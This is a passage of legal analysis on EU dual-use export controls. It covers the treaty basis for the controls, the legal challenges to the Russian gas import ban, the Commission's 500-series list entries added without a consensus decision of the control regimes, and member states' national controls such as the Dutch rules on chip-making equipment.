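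Both acts had the same security aim, but they differed because of the limits of trade policy at the time. In 1994 the Court had held that the Community's exclusive trade power covered services supplied across a border, such as advice by telephone, but not services for which someone has to travel. The 2000 regulation therefore excluded technology transfers and services that involved the movement of people across borders.

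The Lisbon Treaty brought trade in services into the common commercial policy, and in 2021 the legislators included technical assistance in the Dual-Use Regulation. Article 8 requires a licence for assistance related to an Annex I item on the same grounds that trigger the catch-all control on unlisted goods, and providers have the same duty to report as exporters. The rule also covers assistance given inside the EU to a visitor who lives outside it.

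Exemptions include help provided in the countries covered by EU001, the sharing of basic scientific research, and the minimum needed to install or repair an item that already has an export licence.

Over those two decades, the control moved from foreign policy to trade because the treaty's definition of trade broadened, although the control's purpose hardly changed. This suggests that the scope of the trade article matters more than the purpose of a control.

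### Sanctions and the Russian gas ban

Sanctions are the main exception. Under Article 215 TFEU, which deals specifically with them, the Council can cut economic relations with a non-EU country only after it has adopted a foreign-policy decision, normally by unanimity. A trade ban under Article 215 can have the same content as one under the trade article, and a typical export embargo would meet the Court's test for trade policy.

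The overlap led to a dispute in January 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026), which phases out imports of Russian gas, is based on both the trade article and Article 194(2), the energy article. According to the German broadcaster DW, only Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, and either could have vetoed it had it been adopted as a sanction.

Hungary sued in February and Slovakia in April. According to the summary in the Official Journal of the EU, *Case C-398/26* (2026), Slovakia argues that Article 215 is a special rule that takes priority over the general trade article whenever a measure restricts relations with a particular country mainly for foreign-policy reasons. It cites the content of the ban and its adoption during Russia's war against Ukraine. It also alleges that the legislators chose the other articles for a specific purpose, presumably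 to avoid the veto.

The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, called the ban on Russian gas imports "100% legally sound" (Gas Processing News, *EU's Russian gas import ban legally sound, will end 'blackmail'*, 2026). Slovakia's justice minister said the Court had never ruled on such a question (TASR, *Slovakia Set to File Lawsuit with CJEU over Ban on Russian Gas*, 2026). Both cases against the ban were still pending on 11 November 2026, and the Court would not estimate when it might rule, according to the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, which cites the Court's press service (*Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России*, 2026).

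The EU has some precedents for the gas ban. Szép and Schaupp, on Verfassungsblog, mention the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which allows trade restrictions against countries that put economic pressure on the EU, and the EU's rules against trade in instruments of torture. Both use trade powers for political or moral ends, but they apply to any country that meets their conditions, while the gas ban targets one country and one product. Szép and Schaupp also note that the EU had phased out Russian oil through sanctions, and that the Commission hardly explained why gas should be different. However, securing the EU's energy supply is a reason for the ban that does not depend on foreign policy, and the energy article was available for it.

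The Dual-Use Regulation would probably survive if Slovakia won its case against the gas ban. Annex I applies to every destination outside the EU, even if general licences and national decisions favour some countries over others. A regulation that banned sales of a listed machine to one country would look much more like the gas ban.

### Is a control on a rival's technology really trade policy?

Governments increasingly use export controls to slow another country's technological progress. Szydło expects some member states, partly under American influence, to try to restrict other countries' access to key technologies. He doubts that all 27 governments could agree on common rules for products such as chip-making equipment.

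A government could make a serious argument against a common control of this kind. The EU would lose sales and gain nothing commercially. The control would use a trade restriction to preserve a strategic advantage over a rival, which is a foreign policy or national security purpose. Article 4(2) TEU provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so a majority of governments should not be able to impose such a control on the others by calling it trade policy.

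Much of the case law holds that a security motive does not take an export restriction out of trade policy, and the treaties now give trade and foreign policy the same objectives. Article 4(2) TEU does not put everything that concerns national security beyond EU law either. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British intelligence agencies' access to telephone and internet data, the Court held that a national-security purpose cannot by itself make EU law inapplicable. Vroege adds that the treaties allow security exceptions only in a few articles, for clearly defined cases, so a state has to rely on one of those. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) similarly calls for controls that serve foreign and security policy while being "firmly anchored" in trade policy.

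But nearly all of these cases are about member states that wanted to escape EU rules. They establish that a government cannot avoid the trade rules by pleading security, but not that the EU can use its trade powers for any strategic purpose. Opinion 2/15 comes closer to establishing that, but it concerned environmental and labour commitments in an ordinary trade agreement, which are very different from denying technology to a rival.

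The trade test itself is also a problem, because every export ban governs trade and affects it directly. If that were enough, the EU could adopt any trade embargo by qualified majority, and Article 215 would be largely unnecessary. The Court has not yet explained what keeps sanctions from falling under the trade article, and Slovakia's argument depends on this gap.

Article 4(2) may also matter more in practice than the case law suggests. According to Vroege, the Court gives governments wide freedom to decide whether a threat exists, and examines the means they choose more closely. It would be unlikely to overrule a government's judgment on whether a rival's progress in chips endangers it.

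The Dual-Use Regulation mostly avoids the conflict because it leaves individual licensing decisions to member states. A government that disagrees with a new entry in Annex I has to require a licence for the item, but its own officials decide whether to grant one. An EU regulation that ordered every licensing office to refuse sales to a named rival would take that decision away from them and be far more exposed to an objection under Article 4(2). If Slovakia is right about Article 215, the EU would also need a unanimous foreign-policy decision before adopting it.

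## Who decides what goes on the common control list?

The European Commission formally writes the entries in Annex I, which binds every government, but it cannot add an item simply because it thinks the item is dangerous. The Dual-Use Regulation ties the list to promises that governments have made in the international export control regimes. Until 2025, the Commission copied lists that the members of a regime had agreed by consensus. Russia's war against Ukraine made consensus hard to reach, and since November 2025 Annex I has also contained items that the regimes never adopted. The Commission added them because all 27 member states had promised to control them, but it is not obvious that the Regulation allows this.

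### From a regime to Annex I

Most entries on the common control list, Annex I, begin outside the EU, in one of the four export control regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, the Australia Group chemical and biological items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group nuclear items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles. Members propose controls, discuss them at a technical level and change the group's list if no member objects. None of these groups is based on a treaty, so their decisions are political commitments that each member has to write into its own law. Annex I also draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a treaty.

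The EU itself plays little part in deciding what goes on the list. According to the European Commission's 2024 White Paper, it is a member of the Australia Group and an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Only governments take part in the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the member states among them do not agree a common EU position beforehand. When the White Paper came out, eight member states were outside the Missile Technology Control Regime and Cyprus was outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Those states have to apply controls that they had no part in negotiating.

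Articles 17 and 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2021) govern the next stage. Under Article 17(1)(a), the Commission amends Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". This also covers commitments that member states accepted by ratifying a treaty and, where applicable, those the EU itself accepted.

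The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it changes the list. For the 2025 update, it sent the papers to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group on 12 June, according to the explanatory memorandum in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The experts advise but do not vote on the text. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September as a delegated act, which is a Commission measure that amends part of a law.

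Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. Either can stop the act but not amend it, and either can extend the period by two months. The act can take effect early if both tell the Commission they will not object. In 2025 neither objected. The list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day.

The process is slow for a list meant to keep up with technology. Changes the regimes made during 2024 reached EU exporters only in mid-November 2025. Under the urgent procedure in Article 19, an act takes effect at once, and the Commission repeals it if Parliament or the Council objects. But the Commission can use this procedure only to remove destinations from the Union general licences. It removed Russia on 3 May 2022 and published the act the next day. It cannot use the procedure to add a new item to Annex I, even a dangerous one.

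### What the legislators delegated

Article 290 TFEU allows a law to give the Commission the power to supplement or amend that law's non-essential elements. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and the essential elements stay with the legislature.

For the first few years after the Lisbon Treaty, Parliament and the Council had to adopt each update of Annex I as a law. In 2014 they gave the Commission the power to update the list so that it could keep up with the regimes. The 2021 Regulation continued this power for five years at a time, renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission used it six times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its July 2026 report to Parliament and the Council (European Commission).

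Most of these changes fit easily under Article 290. The 2026 update, for example, raised the general output threshold for one class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts, in line with a change in the regimes' lists. Few people would want Parliament to spend months on this. The legislators had already made the political choice to control what the regimes control, and the Commission was only carrying it out.

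It is harder to say when an amendment stops being a technical detail. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled Council rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because the legislature should have adopted them itself. It held that provisions are essential if they require political choices that involve weighing conflicting interests. That case concerned an older form of delegation, but the Court has since applied the same idea to Article 290. Deciding to control a whole new technology involves such a choice, because it requires weighing lost sales and slower research against a security risk.

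Recital 21 of the Regulation describes common lists of dual-use items as "essential elements for an effective export control regime". This is more naturally read as meaning that the system needs a common list, since the legislators who wrote the recital also delegated amendments to the list in Article 17. An exporter could argue from the phrase that the Commission should have no power over the list at all, but that argument would probably fail. The recital does, however, make it harder to dismiss every change to Annex I as a detail.

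The legislators also gave the Commission less discretion over Annex I than over Annex II, which contains the Union general licences. When the Commission changes the destinations in Annex II, it may take "relevant geopolitical developments" into account. Article 17(1)(a), which covers Annex I, does not include that phrase, and an entry that isn't based on a commitment would exceed the delegation.

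### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and like any member it can block changes to their lists. The European Commission's White Paper cites US Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, and think-tank studies as evidence that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement. This evidence is second-hand because the regimes negotiate in private.

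The regimes never stopped changing their lists, so "deadlock" is slightly too strong a word. They adopted amendments in 2023 and 2024, although the Commission described the 2024 changes as few in its 2025 memorandum and blamed Russia's behaviour. The regime changes that the EU took over in 2026 mostly loosened controls. According to the National Law Review, they raised thresholds for lasers and rechargeable batteries and removed the entries for underwater vision and lighting systems. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, did tighten its control on machines that automatically build DNA and RNA chains. The control had covered machines that build chains longer than 1,500 bases, and the group lowered that limit to 500.

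One would expect this pattern from a state that thinks new controls are likely to be used against it. Such a state has a reason to veto controls on advanced chips but not to veto a relaxation for batteries. However, a few cases cannot prove the motive, and other members may have had their own objections to particular proposals.

Without a commitment from a regime, the Commission had nothing to copy into the common control list. In the White Paper it conceded that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, "except in very limited areas", mainly cyber-surveillance. Some governments had started to adopt national lists, and the Commission feared a patchwork of rules that would reopen the loophole of the early 1990s, when goods could leave through the member state with the laxest controls.

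### Two ways around the veto

The White Paper proposed adding items to Annex I that EU governments had supported in the regimes but that a veto had kept off their lists. The Commission thought it could propose amending the Regulation under the ordinary legislative procedure. Alternatively, it could adopt a delegated act, but only if member states could later "confirm that they have taken on such commitments internationally".

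Governments preferred the delegated act to legislation. In the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), ministers called the legislative route unsuitable for reflecting the commitments that states had accepted as members of the export control regimes "in an efficient and sustainable manner". They asked the Commission to analyse whether it could use Article 17 for "temporarily introducing new items" that reflected those commitments. A footnote observed that the Commission then used Article 17 for controls already agreed in the regimes or required by treaties, so ministers knew that they were asking about a new use of the article.

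Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that ministers wanted new legislation, when in fact they had rejected that route. It also quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, describing the controls as "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". This makes it sound as if the members had already agreed and Russia blocked only the formal adoption. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, so a proposal that Russia rejected had not been agreed, even if every other member supported it.

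### The 500 series

On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission put these items into the update it was already preparing, and they became the first entries in the 500 series.

The series gets its name from the numbering of Annex I. In an entry such as 3B501, the 3 stands for the category, electronics, and the B for production and test equipment. The hundreds digit shows where the control comes from. Wassenaar entries have a 0, missile entries a 1, Nuclear Suppliers Group entries a 2, Australia Group entries a 3 and Chemical Weapons Convention entries a 4. The new controls came from none of these sources, so they have the next free number, 5.

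The 2025 entries included quantum computers, very powerful chips and equipment for making semiconductors. The governments notified more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the Commission used them to extend the series that autumn. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) and *Check your material master* (2026) by AEB, which sells export control software, give the dates of adoption and publication.

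| Step | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Governments notify extra commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the delegated act | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| New list takes effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
| Act | Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 | Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 |

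The 2026 extension concentrates on chips for data centres and the machines that make advanced chips, including tools for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuit patterns. But it also covers items with little connection to computing. The National Law Review reports that these include equipment for producing silicon carbide fibres, 3D printers for explosive or propellant devices, heat-resistant ceramic composites and technology for gas turbine compressors. Another new entry covers databases for equipment that uses radio signals to set off roadside bombs early or stop them from exploding.

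The Commission also narrowed one of the 2025 controls. Quantum computers remain on the list, but a general entry for computer technology no longer covers the know-how for developing, producing or using them. Separate controls still apply to technology for developing or producing certain quantum components, such as qubit devices. The Commission can therefore cut back entries in the series after a year, but none has an expiry date. The operative part of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) has two articles, one replacing Annex I and the other setting the date it takes effect, and the Council's word "temporarily" does not appear in the act.

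Each new entry also has effects outside the licensing system. The EU's sanctions regulation on Russia bans exports of the dual-use goods listed in Annex I, with some exceptions, so the ban has applied to the new items since 20 November 2026 without another Council vote. Norway, which is outside the EU but belongs to the regimes, copies Annex I into its own export rules and was expected to add the 2026 items too.

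### Does Article 17 allow this?

The European Commission's published legal argument is one sentence in its 2025 memorandum. The Commission argues that its power under Article 17 extends to commitments that member states have made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement but that the Arrangement has not yet added to its list.

The wording of Article 17(1)(a) supports this argument. It requires commitments that states "have accepted" and does not mention consensus or a decision by a regime. All 27 governments told the Commission they had accepted such commitments. The next paragraph, on Annex II, refers to regime commitments "such as amendments to control lists". This suggests the legislators saw a change to a regime's list as one kind of commitment among several.

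The Commission's position is also stronger because the regimes are informal. Wassenaar decisions are not legally binding, and a member's promise to control an item is a political commitment. If such promises are a sufficient basis for Annex I when Russia also makes them, it is hard to see why the promises of 27 EU governments should count for less because Russia refuses. On this view, EU law depends on what the members have promised, and a regime's list is a record of those promises.

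Any government could also have blocked the delegated acts by withholding its commitment, and Parliament or the Council could have blocked them by objecting. If the Regulation is meant to give exporters the same rules across the EU, a common entry on quantum computers serves that purpose better than separate national ones.

The phrase "as members of" is the main obstacle. Almost every EU state is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even when it acts outside that regime. If membership alone were enough, any promise that EU governments made to each other about any item would meet the condition. The reference to the regimes would then no longer limit the Commission's power, and Article 17(1)(a) would in effect let it add whatever all the governments agreed on. The phrase limits that power more if it refers to commitments that states take on through a regime and under its procedures, and Wassenaar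 decides by consensus.

According to recital 3 of the Commission's 2025 act, the states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". The word "also" implies that they accepted them in another capacity too. The reason may be Cyprus, which was outside the Arrangement in January 2024. If it was still outside in May 2025, it could not have accepted anything as a member. That alone would not make the entries unlawful, since Annex I has long included missile controls from a regime to which eight member states did not belong. However, that regime had itself adopted those controls.

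The Commission later used firmer language, and its July 2026 report refers simply to commitments that states undertook "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". For the 2026 update, it announced that states had accepted the additional commitments within the Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. This is close to the condition that the Council set in 2024. But neither the 2025 act nor its memorandum contains the text of the commitments or explains whether the governments made them to other Wassenaar members or only to one another.

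Another objection is that the Regulation already provides for new technologies that might create risks before a regime could respond. According to recital 10, member states should then coordinate their own responses and afterwards seek equivalent multilateral controls. Articles 9 and 10 provide for this through national control lists, which other member states may follow but do not have to. It is odd to find a second answer to the same problem in Article 17, especially one that binds all 27 states. A defender of the 500 series would reply that national lists are for a different situation, in which some governments want a control and others do not.

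The objection is more serious under Article 290, which requires a law to define the scope of the power it delegates. Under the broad reading, governments define that scope afterwards, in notifications to the Commission, and could choose the technologies and thresholds without a proposal that Parliament could amend. Controlling quantum computers or data-centre chips also looks much more like the weighing of conflicting interests that the Court regards as essential than setting a new threshold for lasers does.

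Parliament has no vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement either, so it could not amend an ordinary regime decision any more than it could amend a commitment among the 27. An Article 290 argument based only on Parliament's absence therefore goes too far, because it would rule out every update of Annex I. The argument is stronger if it is based on who else has to agree. In 2021, Parliament and the Council tied the list to regimes in which the United States, Japan and other competitors also have to accept a control. This gives European exporters some protection against losing sales to rivals with looser rules. A commitment among EU governments alone does not, although several of those competitors may have similar controls of their own.

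The division of powers between the EU and its members raises another problem. Since *Werner*, a state has needed EU authorisation to restrict dual-use exports. Article 17 presupposes that states may negotiate and accept commitments in the regimes. If the promises of 2025 and 2026 were not regime commitments, it is less clear what entitled 27 governments to agree on common export restrictions among themselves and have the Commission enact them, though they could still have adopted national controls under Article 9.

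In practice the arrangement resembles the 1994 compromise, since a single government can again keep an item off the list, this time by declining to accept the commitment. But Parliament can now veto the delegated act, and the Court of Justice can review it. A government that changes its mind after the Commission has adopted the act cannot stop it alone, because the Council can object only by qualified majority. It is uncertain what happens if a government withdraws its commitment after the entry is in force. If the entry is valid only because all 27 states accepted it, the Commission might have to delete it.

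The Court of Justice would probably uphold an entry that began as a Wassenaar proposal and failed only because Russia vetoed it. States would have negotiated and supported the control in the regime, so "as members of" would describe what they did. The White Paper was also written with this case in mind. The Commission would have a much weaker case for an item that the governments first discussed among themselves in Brussels. The published texts do not show which entries, if any, are of this kind. The question matters more as the series grows, since the 2026 additions are varied and some look very different from the emerging technologies that Russia reportedly blocked.

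There appears to be no court ruling or published legal opinion on the validity of the 500 series, and no sign of a legal challenge. Law firms have mostly explained the new entries to exporters. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* traces the update to the White Paper's second route and to Article 17(1) without asking whether the article is wide enough. Others treat the change as political. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič presented the amendments as a significant shift away from relying on international consensus. The European Parliament's research service told members that many experts saw the update as a sign that the EU was consolidating its powers over export controls, according to the trade publication WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).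 Members had until 8 November 2025 to object and did not.

The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the entries are lawful. The institutions best placed to sue had all gone along with the update, and an exporter has little reason to spend years in court if it expects to get a licence. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by amending Article 17 to cover commitments that all member states accept without a regime decision. The Commission must evaluate the Regulation by 10 September 2028, which would be an obvious time to propose the amendment. But the amendment would have to go through the ordinary legislative procedure, which ministers wanted to avoid in 2024, and Parliament could ask for a larger role in return.

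## What can a member state still decide alone?

Each member state makes most decisions about dual-use exports alone, although all 27 governments had to agree to the newest entries in Annex I. It grants or refuses its exporters' licences, and it can require a licence for goods that Annex I does not list. This field is reserved for the EU, so under *Werner* a state needs EU authorisation to restrict exports. The Dual-Use Regulation gives states that authorisation.

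Recital 26 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 places national measures "in the framework of the common commercial policy". Parliament and the Council could therefore amend the Regulation to narrow member states' power to adopt such measures, even if some governments voted against. That is unlikely, because a qualified majority of ministers would have to vote to limit their own governments' freedom.

### Granting and refusing licences

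Article 15 requires an authority deciding on an application to consider everything relevant, including sanctions and the risk of diversion. It does not list human rights separately, but they fall under national foreign and security policy, because Article 15 refers under that heading to the Common Position on arms exports, and recital 2 expressly mentions human rights.

The article does not rank these considerations or define when an authority must refuse. Two authorities can reach opposite decisions about the same buyer, and both may have complied with EU law.

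States can also add considerations, since the list is open. Finland's *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2024) requires officials to consider Finland's continued access to controlled goods from abroad and any restrictions on re-exporting them. A Finnish company could lose a sale because the country that supplied a component might object.

The national authority can suspend, change or revoke a licence after granting it. It can also bar a company from using the Union general licences if it reasonably suspects that the company cannot comply with the rules.

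Governments can also use their discretion to make exporting easier. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 8 May, shows that Germany has 13 national general licences in force and France has eight, while 19 states have none in use. One of the German licences covers certain heat exchangers, valves and pumps. A Portuguese company selling the same goods to the same customer may have to apply for a licence.

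### Unlisted goods and suspicious buyers

Article 4 contains the general catch-all control. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses:

- weapons of mass destruction, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military items that left a member state without the required licence.

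A military end use includes making or testing weapons. An unlisted milling machine going to an arms factory in an embargoed country therefore falls under the article, even though the machine will not become part of a weapon.

When an exporter reports that it knows of such a use, the authority decides whether to require a licence. Article 4(3) also allows a state to require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. The Commission's note lists 16 of the 27 states as using this option. Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland are among the other 11.

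An Austrian company needs a licence to export an unlisted pump if it has grounds to suspect that the buyer works for a missile programme. A German company with the same suspicion but no actual knowledge needs one only if the licensing office has contacted it about the sale. The Austrian rule covers more exports, but companies must judge how much doubt amounts to grounds for suspicion.

Some of the 16 countries have less strict rules than the total implies. In Belgium, where the regions license exports, the note records the rule only for Flanders and Wallonia. Finland is counted, but section 5 of its act only requires an exporter who has suspicions to notify the foreign ministry.

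A member state that imposes a catch-all control must give the other member states and the Commission the relevant information, unless it considers the transaction or the information too sensitive. Authorities in one state may therefore be unaware of a buyer that another state has identified as a risk.

### Cyber-surveillance items

Article 5 works the same way for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, but the uses that trigger it are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. The exporter must report what it learns from its own checks on the customer. Ten states (Belgium only in part) also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

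Governments can coordinate more closely here than under Article 4. If all member states notify each other that they would require a licence for essentially identical transactions, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. Any one state can prevent publication by not making that notification, and each state still has to impose the licence requirement itself.

Refusals of cyber-surveillance licences seem to have become rarer. In 2022 member states granted 224 and refused 37, or about one in seven, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). In 2024 they refused about one in 24. These figures combine listed and unlisted items, so they do not show how often decisions depended on Article 5. Exporters may also have become better at avoiding applications likely to be refused.

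### National control lists

Article 9 gives states the widest of these powers. A state may ban the export of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. It doesn't need the agreement of an export control regime or of any other government. It must notify the Commission and the other states of its measure without delay and give "the precise reasons" for it. The Commission publishes the measure and cannot veto it, but could take the state to the Court of Justice if it thought the measure unlawful.

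The Commission's information note records 19 states as having controls under Article 9. About half of these have only a general power in national law to impose controls when they see a need. Nine describe controls on particular goods, and their choices have little in common:

- Germany requires a licence for heavy trucks going to Iran, and for some quantum and chip-making equipment going almost anywhere outside the EU and its closest partners.
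- France controls certain helicopters, tear gas and quantum technology.
- Italy controls piston engines for aircraft, including drones, if their final destination is Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.
- Latvia lists powerful air guns and night-vision sights.
- Lithuania bans a long list of goods, from ball bearings to smartphones, from leaving by road for non-EU countries. Its only such neighbours are Russia and Belarus.

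The Italian and Lithuanian measures look like attempts to stop goods from reaching Russia through third countries or reaching Iranian drone makers, rather than controls on sensitive technology. Article 9 is broad enough for both kinds of measure. Finland also uses it for its own catch-all, which lets the foreign ministry require a licence for any unlisted item whose use would significantly endanger public security or Finland's national security.

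Some entries on national lists become obsolete when Annex I is updated to cover the same items. Finland's act contained its first national list, covering chips, quantum computers and related equipment. According to the Commission's note, only the entries on certain advanced chips, computers and related technology still have any effect since the 500 series was added to Annex I in November 2025.

### Using another state's list

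Under Article 10, a member state can require an export licence based on another state's national list. This became possible in practice on 20 October 2023, when the Commission published its first compilation of national lists (University of Liège, 2023). That compilation contained Spanish and Dutch controls, and the Commission added French ones in September 2024. The latest edition contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026).

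One member state's published control list applies to an exporter in another only if the exporter's own authority tells it that the items are or may be intended for uses that raise public-security or human-rights concerns. Suppose that in late 2023 a German chipmaker wanted to sell a used Dutch lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on chips, to a buyer in China. The Dutch licence requirement covered only exports from the Netherlands, so it did not apply to a machine in Dresden. Germany could have required a licence under Article 10, but only if its officials had heard of the sale and contacted the seller.

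Article 10 is therefore closer to a catch-all control than to a common list. It does little more than save a government the work of drafting its own list entry.

It is also unclear which national lists count under Article 10. Germany's list is not in the compilation, although the Commission printed it in full in its information note. Article 10 requires a list to be published under Article 9(4), which provides for both documents, so another state could argue that the German list qualifies. National officials have discussed the difference between a "national measure" and a "national control list" in the Dual-Use Coordination Group, but the Commission's 2025 report does not report an outcome.

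### The Dutch controls on chip-making equipment

The most important national controls under Article 9 are those of the Netherlands, home to ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines. On 23 June 2023 the minister for foreign trade, Liesje Schreinemacher, signed an order requiring a licence to export some advanced chip-making equipment. A Dutch decree on strategic goods, which relies on Article 9, gives the minister this power.

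The official ground was public security. In the explanatory note to the Dutch order, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the minister argued that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to military systems and weapons of mass destruction. The government therefore needed to check the end user and the end use before a machine left the country. She added that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not say what these were.

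Schreinemacher had announced the controls to the Dutch parliament in a letter in March 2023, but the order needed only her signature. In Finland, parliament adopted the national list on 18 June 2024 as part of an act, according to *Finnish Export Controls Adapt to Technological Developments amid Geopolitical Tensions* (2024) by the law firm Borenius. Article 9 leaves the choice between a ministerial order and an act of parliament to each state's own law.

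A later minister, Reinette Klever, widened the Dutch controls in 2024 and again in 2025, each time through a *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* published in the Staatscourant. Much of the change concerned overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine aligns one printed layer of a chip with the layer below, where a smaller number means greater accuracy.

| Order signed | In force | Main equipment added | Expected licence applications |
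|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Lithography machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less; some equipment for depositing thin layers | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 2 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Lithography machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
| 13 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | More deposition equipment; cleaning, measuring and inspection equipment; software for designing lithography masks | No estimate |

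The numbers of applications are small because only a few Dutch companies make this equipment. But a single machine can be very expensive, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the value of the trade. Each order also covers related software and technology, and the 2025 order includes equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by as little as 1%.

The Netherlands also adopted a separate order in October 2024, Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), which added controls on items such as 3D printers. The government withdrew it through Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), signed five days after the first 500-series entries took effect. The EU list had probably made it unnecessary. The November 2025 order also amended the chip-equipment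 controls but kept them in place.

None of the three orders in the table names a target country. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that the Dutch measure was mainly meant for exports to China and followed American policy. The Dutch government stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would assess each application separately and that there was no export ban.

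The military argument for treating the Dutch controls as a matter of public security is strong. It resembles the reason Germany gave for controlling furnaces in *Werner*, and the Court accepts that security and foreign policy are hard to separate. Following an ally's policy does not invalidate the Dutch reasons if the Netherlands shares the concern. The argument would be much weaker if the controls were mainly meant to protect a commercial lead, since the Court does not accept purely economic reasons.

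The link to military use also weakens as the controls spread to less accurate machines. The only argument in the note to the 2024 order is that these machines can be relevant to the production of advanced chips. A court would probably still accept a licence requirement, because the authority could approve harmless sales. A practice of refusing every sale to China would be harder to defend, since Article 15 requires the authority to consider all the relevant facts of an application.

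### Limits on national discretion

A national control has to fit one of the grounds in the Regulation. The German foreign trade act still allows officials to restrict individual transactions to protect Germany's foreign relations, one of the purposes at issue in *Werner*. Article 9 does not mention foreign relations, so restricting a dual-use export for that purpose needs a link to public security or human rights, or another basis in EU law.

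The measure must also pass the proportionality test from *Leifer*. A licence requirement passes more easily than a ban, and a control on a few risky destinations passes more easily than a worldwide one. Germany exempts close partners such as Japan and the United States from its controls on chip-making equipment. The Dutch order of 2023 has no such exemption, although the minister can still approve sales to these countries.

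Article 16 limits discretion by requiring governments to consult each other about earlier refusals. Before granting a licence, an authority must check whether another state has refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning one with the same end-user or consignee and items with essentially the same technical characteristics. If so, it must ask that state, which has ten working days to say whether it considers the two transactions essentially identical. A state that doesn't reply is treated as having said no. The authorities can extend the period to 30 working days if they need more information. After the consultation, the authority may still grant the licence, but it must explain its decision to all the other states and the Commission.

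These consultations prevent a buyer from obtaining in Italy what Germany has refused without Germany's knowledge, but Italy can still authorise the export. Articles 4 and 5 extend the procedure to unlisted items. Article 9 has no such clause, but the one in Article 4 refers to unlisted items in general and could also cover refusals under a national list.

A state can also ask another to refuse or revoke a licence because the export might harm its essential security interests. The two must then consult for up to ten working days, but the second state may still grant the licence or leave it in place. Another state's objection is binding only if the goods are on its territory, as in the example of the German machine in a Czech warehouse. Finland's act excludes that procedure for items on its national list, and its foreign ministry issues those licences itself, wherever in the EU the exporter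 has its seat.

National lists also reopen the loophole of the early 1990s, because an exporter can ship goods abroad through a member state that lacks the control. Article 11 allows a state to require a licence for the shipment to that other member state if a direct export would need a licence, nobody will process the goods on the way, and the exporter or the authority knows that the final destination is outside the EU. Fourteen states have provided for this, including the Netherlands and, in part, Belgium. France, Spain and Italy, which all have national lists, have not.

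### Should governments coordinate more?

The Commission thinks member states should coordinate their national controls. Its 2024 White Paper proposed a senior-level forum for political coordination and a mechanism for coordinating new national lists, along with the common controls that became the 500 series. Its main concern is that different national rules distort competition and open gaps in the controls. Borenius agrees that national lists disrupt the internal market, though it notes that Finnish controls directly affect only a limited number of companies.

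The Dutch case suggests another reason for coordination. A government that restricts exports alone also has to deal alone with pressure from the United States to do more and from China to do less. Under a common control, 27 governments would share that pressure.

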